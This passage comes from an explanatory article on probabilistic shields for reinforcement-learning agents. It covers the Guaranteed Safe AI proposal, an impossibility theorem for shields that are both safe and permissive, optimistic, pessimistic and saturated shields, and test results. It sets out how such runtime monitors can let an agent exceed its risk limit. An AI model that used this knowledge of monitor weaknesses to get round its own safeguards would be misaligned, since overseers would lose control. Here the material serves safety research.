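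"The drone eventually arrives" is different. It is a liveness property, which no finite run can violate, because a drone that has circled all day may still arrive tomorrow. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a shield can keep the drone out of states from which it could never arrive, such as those with too little battery left. But a drone that can recharge could circle forever without entering such a state.

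One solution is to assume that the agent sometimes acts at random, as many agents do during training. It will then eventually find a route to the destination, if the shield always leaves one open. Without such an assumption, the shield has to force the drone to go at some point, and it is hard to say when, because any intervention might come just before the drone would have gone by itself. Könighofer and colleagues mention one approach, which assigns penalties to interfering and to violating the property, and uses them to decide when to step in.

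The numbers in a specification can matter as much as its form. In another of Brorholt and colleagues' tests, the agent chose between a safe road and a riskier one with more reward, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same as with no shield. When it looked 100 steps ahead, the policy was never unsafe.

Before computing a shield, the algorithm converts the specification into a set of bad states, but it does not check whether the designers named the right ones. If they forbid collisions with buildings but forget about people, the shield will let a drone fly into a crowd even though the proof is correct.

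### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) makes a broader proposal for AI safety that also depends on a model and a specification. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. A world model describes how the system's environment behaves, a safety specification states the property the system should satisfy, and a verifier provides assurance that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

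Each component has a counterpart in a shield: the MDP, the set of bad states and the algorithm that computes the allowed actions. The main difference is that nobody has to verify the agent behind a shield.

Könighofer and colleagues cite the proposal only to support their statement that RL provides no safety guarantees during learning or deployment, which does not amount to endorsing the programme. Junges's pages on runtime assurance and on the Furore project do not discuss language models or catastrophic risk, and his views on these subjects cannot be inferred from his work on shields.

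Guaranteed safe AI also faces the survey's question of how to obtain a reliable world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. For a drone on a grid, these effects may be only wind, buildings and other aircraft, but a system that acts in more varied settings has many more. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the model need not be complete, since the detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system. This makes the task smaller, but someone still has to know which details matter, and the designers with the outdated map got that wrong.

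*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that people can analyse formally, and use them to detect and correct departures from the specification. As evidence that this is feasible, the paper cites existing methods that learn world models with a measurable error. The shields with learned probabilities are a small-scale version of the idea. They work in simulated environments with at most a few thousand states, and their designers still had to supply the bad states and either the transition graph or a minimum probability.

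## Why accepted risk weakens the guarantee, 2020 to 2026

Even with a perfect model and a well-chosen specification, a shield that accepts some risk can let an agent exceed its limit. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in their survey. An agent passes through four states in a row. In each, it chooses between a harmless action *A* and an action *B* that leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification limits the probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps to 0.1. An agent that takes *B* once is exactly at the limit, but one that takes it every time has a risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.344.

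Suppose the agent has reached the second state and proposes *B*. The designers of the shield have three options:

- Allow *B*, because the agent can still keep its future risk within the limit by taking *A* from then on.
- Allow *B* only if the agent did not take it in the first state.
- Never allow *B*.

Forbidding *B* altogether works here, but in other models it can leave the agent with no action, even though a safe policy exists. Tracking earlier risks is closer to the sets of allowed actions that Junges and colleagues computed in 2015. According to the survey, such methods tend to be overcautious and hard to compute, and they restrict an agent because of risks it has already survived. Könighofer and colleagues therefore judge each decision by itself. They acknowledge the "clear downside" that the shield allows *B* in every state, so the agent may take it every time. In a chain of 20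 such states, doing so would raise the risk to 88%.

The specification limits the risk of the whole run, calculated before it starts, and this calculation includes the runs in which the agent does not survive. The point about survived risks is reasonable if the question is how much danger the agent is in now, since an agent that took *B* and survived is no worse off than one that took *A*.

Shields of this kind are still in use. Brorholt and colleagues explain that their shield ignores past risk to keep the computation tractable, and that the agent may therefore reach states where the guarantee no longer holds.

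The delta rule from 2020, which compares each action with the safest one available, doesn't bound the total risk either. Jansen and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their shield lets an agent keep to safety constraints "with high probability", but the rule doesn't use the specification's limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1, δ is 0.5 and the safest action has a risk of 0.1. The rule then allows an action with a risk of 0.2, which breaks the limit in a single decision. The rule can also be too strict. If the safest action has no risk, the rule blocks every action that has any. Heck and colleagues proved in 2026 that both failures can occur for every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1. Junges is a co-author of the 2020 paper, the survey and the 2026 paper.

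A simple remedy is to give each step its own risk allowance. *RECREG* (2026) describes a shield with a safe backup policy, which takes over when the agent's action is too risky. The paper proves that the total risk stays within the limit if the allowances add up to no more than the limit and the backup policy meets the limit by itself. This bound is easy to enforce but can be stricter than necessary. If the designers divide 0.1 equally among the four steps, each step gets 0.025 and the agent can never take *B*, although taking it once would be safe.

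### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues asked how much a shield can guarantee when the limit applies to the whole run. They define two properties that an ideal shield would have:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, its total risk with the shield is within the limit.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if a policy is within the limit without a shield, the shield never changes any of its actions.

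An absolute shield has both properties when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP for which no shield has both.

Their proof uses a limit of 0.5. Suppose a gust carries a drone to the left or to the right, each with probability 0.5. On either side, the drone can take a careful action, which is harmless, or a fatal one, which always ends in a crash. The five states are the start, the two sides, the crash and a safe ending.

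| Action on the left | Action on the right | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0 | Yes |
| Fatal | Careful | 0.5 | Yes |
| Careful | Fatal | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 1 | No |

Suppose the gust has carried the drone to the left and the agent proposes the fatal action. Blocking it would also interfere with the policy that is fatal on the left and careful on the right, because the two policies look identical at that point. That policy is within the limit, so a shield that blocks the action is not strongly permissive.

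If the shield allows the fatal action on the left, it must block the fatal action on the right, or the total risk could reach 1. But then it interferes with the policy that is careful on the left and fatal on the right, which is also within the limit. So whatever the shield does, it lacks one of the two properties.

The proof works for other limits if the gust can also end the run immediately. For a limit of 0.1, the gust could crash the drone with probability 0.05, end the run safely with probability 0.85, and carry the drone to each side with probability 0.05. The total risk is then 0.1 with a fatal action on one side and 0.15 with fatal actions on both sides.

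A shield observes only one run, but the total risk depends on what the agent would do in all possible runs. When the drone is on the left, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. This missing information doesn't matter for absolute safety, because any run that could end in a crash breaks the specification by itself. A faster computer or a better algorithm could not supply it, because it concerns events that did not happen. Designers could obtain it by analysing the agent's whole policy in advance, but shields are useful largely because they make that analysis unnecessary.

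The theorem doesn't rule out a shield with both properties for a particular model. But optional risks on different branches are a simple pattern that many realistic models probably contain.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues next considered shields that keep one of the strong properties and weaken the other. Their shields record the whole run so far, and if the agent chooses actions at random, they also receive the probability of each action.

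An optimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every branch it did not visit. It intervenes only when the agent's choices in the current run can't belong to any policy within the risk limit. It is strongly permissive, so it never interferes with a safe policy, but it does not bound the total risk. A pessimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible on those branches, so it bounds the total risk but blocks many safe policies.

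The optimistic shield keeps a running total called the incurred risk. Each choice adds

(probability of reaching this choice) × (lowest total risk after the choice − lowest total risk before it).

The shield allows a choice if the incurred risk is at most the limit minus the lowest risk possible from the start. The pessimistic shield instead adds up the incurred safety, which is the amount by which the agent's choices have reduced the highest possible risk. It allows a choice only if this reduction brings the highest possible risk to the limit or below.

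In an example from the paper, the agent makes three moves with a risk limit of 0.2. In each of the first two, it can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% risk of failure. The last move has a 10% risk whatever the agent does. The total risk therefore ranges from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. On the first move, the agent proposes to choose between the two actions with equal probability.

| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
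|---|---|---|
| Assumed later behaviour | As safe as possible | As dangerous as possible |
| Total risk if the agent makes this choice | 0.145 | 0.2305 |
| Quantity the shield checks | Incurred risk: 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045 | Incurred safety: 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405 |
| Requirement | At most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | At least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 |
| Decision | Allow | Block |

Both shields would stop the repeated risks in the survey's thought experiment, at least if the agent doesn't choose at random. With the optimistic shield, taking *B* in the first state uses the whole budget of 0.1. Taking it again would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. The pessimistic shield allows *B* only in the last state, so the agent can take it only once.

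But the optimistic shield does not prevent risks from adding up across branches. In the gust example, it allows the fatal action on both sides, because the risk incurred in each run is only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The drone then always crashes, even though the limit is 0.5. The pessimistic shield blocks the fatal action on both sides, which is stricter than necessary.

### Using the whole risk budget

A better shield for the drone would allow the fatal action on one side only. Or it could split the risk between the sides, for example by letting the agent take the fatal action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right. The total risk would then be at most 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5.

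Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it is strongly safe and could not allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. They proved that every MDP has at least one saturated shield. There are usually several, and each allows some safe policies that another forbids, so designers have to decide where the agent may take the accepted risk.

The paper's method bases this decision on the agent's own behaviour. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a record of choices the agent has proposed. For each one, it calculates the highest total risk that any agent could reach if the shield also allowed that choice. It adds the choice if this risk is within the limit and discards it otherwise. The order of the record matters because a useless choice near the start can use up allowed risk that a more valuable later one would have needed.

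The offline version builds the shield from an existing record. The online version starts without a record and updates the shield after each episode, so it blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it but may allow that choice in later episodes.

Updating the shield during an episode would be quicker, but it can make the agent unsafe. Suppose the drone is on the left and proposes the fatal action. Adding this choice to the shield brings the highest total risk to 0.5, which is within the limit, so the shield allows it at once. If the gust had carried the drone to the right, the same procedure would have allowed the fatal action there too. Each updated shield is safe, but the procedure lets the drone crash on either side, so the total risk is 1. If the shield changes only between episodes, the same rules apply to both branches, and the total risk in each episode stays within the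 limit.

The limit still applies to each episode separately. If an agent used its full allowance of 0.05 in each of 100 independent episodes, the probability of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Designers who can't accept a failure during training have to choose a much smaller limit or train in a simulator.

### How the new shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models: a corridor with slippery cells and a pit (15 states), a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out (797 states), and two drone deliveries (1,859 and about 87,000 states). They used three agents for each model. A greedy agent pursued only the reward, a timid one had learned from modified rewards to prefer safe actions, and a random one chose among all actions with equal probability. Each agent ran with three limits, and episodes lasted 50 steps.

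The table gives results for the greedy agent on the smaller drone model with a limit of 0.2. The additive delta-shield, a variant of the 2020 rule, allows an action if its risk is at most a fixed amount above that of the safest action. The memoryless shield is an offline shield that considers only the current state.

| Shield | Probability of reaching a bad state | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
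| None | 0.240 | All |
| Additive delta-shield | 0.240 | All |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | All |
| Offline | 0.200 | 65.6% |
| Online | 0.160 | 53.8% |
| Memoryless | 0.054 | 23.9% |
| Absolute | 0 | 20.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 20.7% |

The additive delta-shield and the optimistic shield had no effect here. The optimistic shield appears slightly riskier than no shield because the figures for the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields come from simulations. The offline shield reached exactly its permitted risk and allowed more than three times as many actions as the absolute shield. With a limit of 0.05, the offline shield allowed 25.9% of actions, a much smaller gain.

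The optimistic shield gave random agents little protection. With a limit of 0.05, the random agent still reached a bad state with probability 0.78 on the larger drone model and 0.73 in the corridor. In the corridor, the risk was about the same without a shield. A random agent spreads its behaviour over many runs, so each run is improbable and adds little to the incurred risk.

The additive delta-shield was sometimes the better choice. On the larger drone model, with the greedy agent and a limit of 0.2, it allowed 91.5% of actions at a risk of 0.139, while the offline shield allowed 74.3% at a risk of 0.200. It was also safe and clearly more permissive for the timid and random agents on the smaller drone model at the same limit. But its safety depends on the agent, whereas the proof for the offline, online and memoryless shields covers every agent. With the random agent on the larger drone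 model and a limit of 0.05, the delta-shield's risk was 0.101, about twice the limit.

Remembering the whole run usually helped, but not always. For the random agent on the smaller drone model with a limit of 0.2, the offline shield allowed no more than the absolute one (72.2%), while the memoryless shield allowed 81.2%. This is probably because a random agent rarely repeats a run exactly, so a permission tied to one run is seldom useful again.

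The computation was manageable at this scale. The online shield, the slowest, processed at least 700 decisions a second in the main tests, including simulation time. It slows down as episodes get longer, and processed only about 300 a second on the smaller drone model with 200-step episodes. All the new shields require a fully known MDP. Earlier shields reached a useful size by relying on models that contain only the safety-relevant features, which Heck and colleagues leave to future work.

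### Letting the agent divide the risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the total risk differently. They add a safety level to each state, which is the highest risk the agent may still take from there. It starts at the specification's limit. With each action, the agent also chooses a safety level for every state that might come next. The average of these levels, weighted by each state's probability, must not exceed the current level. No level may be below the smallest risk achievable from its state, because the agent could not keep to a lower one.

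In the gust example, the drone starts with a level of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. It may then take the fatal action on the left but not on the right. It can also do the reverse, but it can't assign 1 to both sides. In the survey's thought experiment, an agent that takes *B* in the first state uses up its level of 0.1 and continues with a level of 0, which rules out *B* from then on.

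Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall proved that the total risk stays within the limit during and after training, and that the best safe policy remains available if the smallest achievable risks are known exactly. The 2026 method by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which works with ranges of probabilities, also has the agent divide its risk. Their shield has a safety guarantee, and they proved that, under mild assumptions, it also allows every safe policy.

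This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the two results concern different kinds of shield. In the theorem, the shield has to decide without information about what the agent would do on the other branches. An agent that assigns safety levels commits in advance to a limit on every branch, which gives the shield the missing information.

The agent has more to learn because its states and actions now include safety levels. In the 2025 tests, the shielded agents stayed within the limits throughout, in six simulated environments with limits from 0.001 to 0.05. One was a version of PAC-MAN with more than 100,000 states with the coins left out. The shielded agents learned slightly more slowly than unshielded ones in most environments, and much more slowly in two where they had to cross a grid without falling into lava. There, the direct route was too dangerous, so they had to find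 a longer one.

Heck and colleagues did not test this method, so it is unclear which approach earns more reward in practice. Their shields need only the agent's proposed choices, which makes them easier to attach to a trained agent. The 2025 method preserves the best safe policy, but someone has to train the agent to choose safety levels or choose them for it. The 2026 implementation by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues uses a rule of thumb to choose them. If the rule divides the risk badly, the agent remains safe but may earn less reward than a better division would allow.
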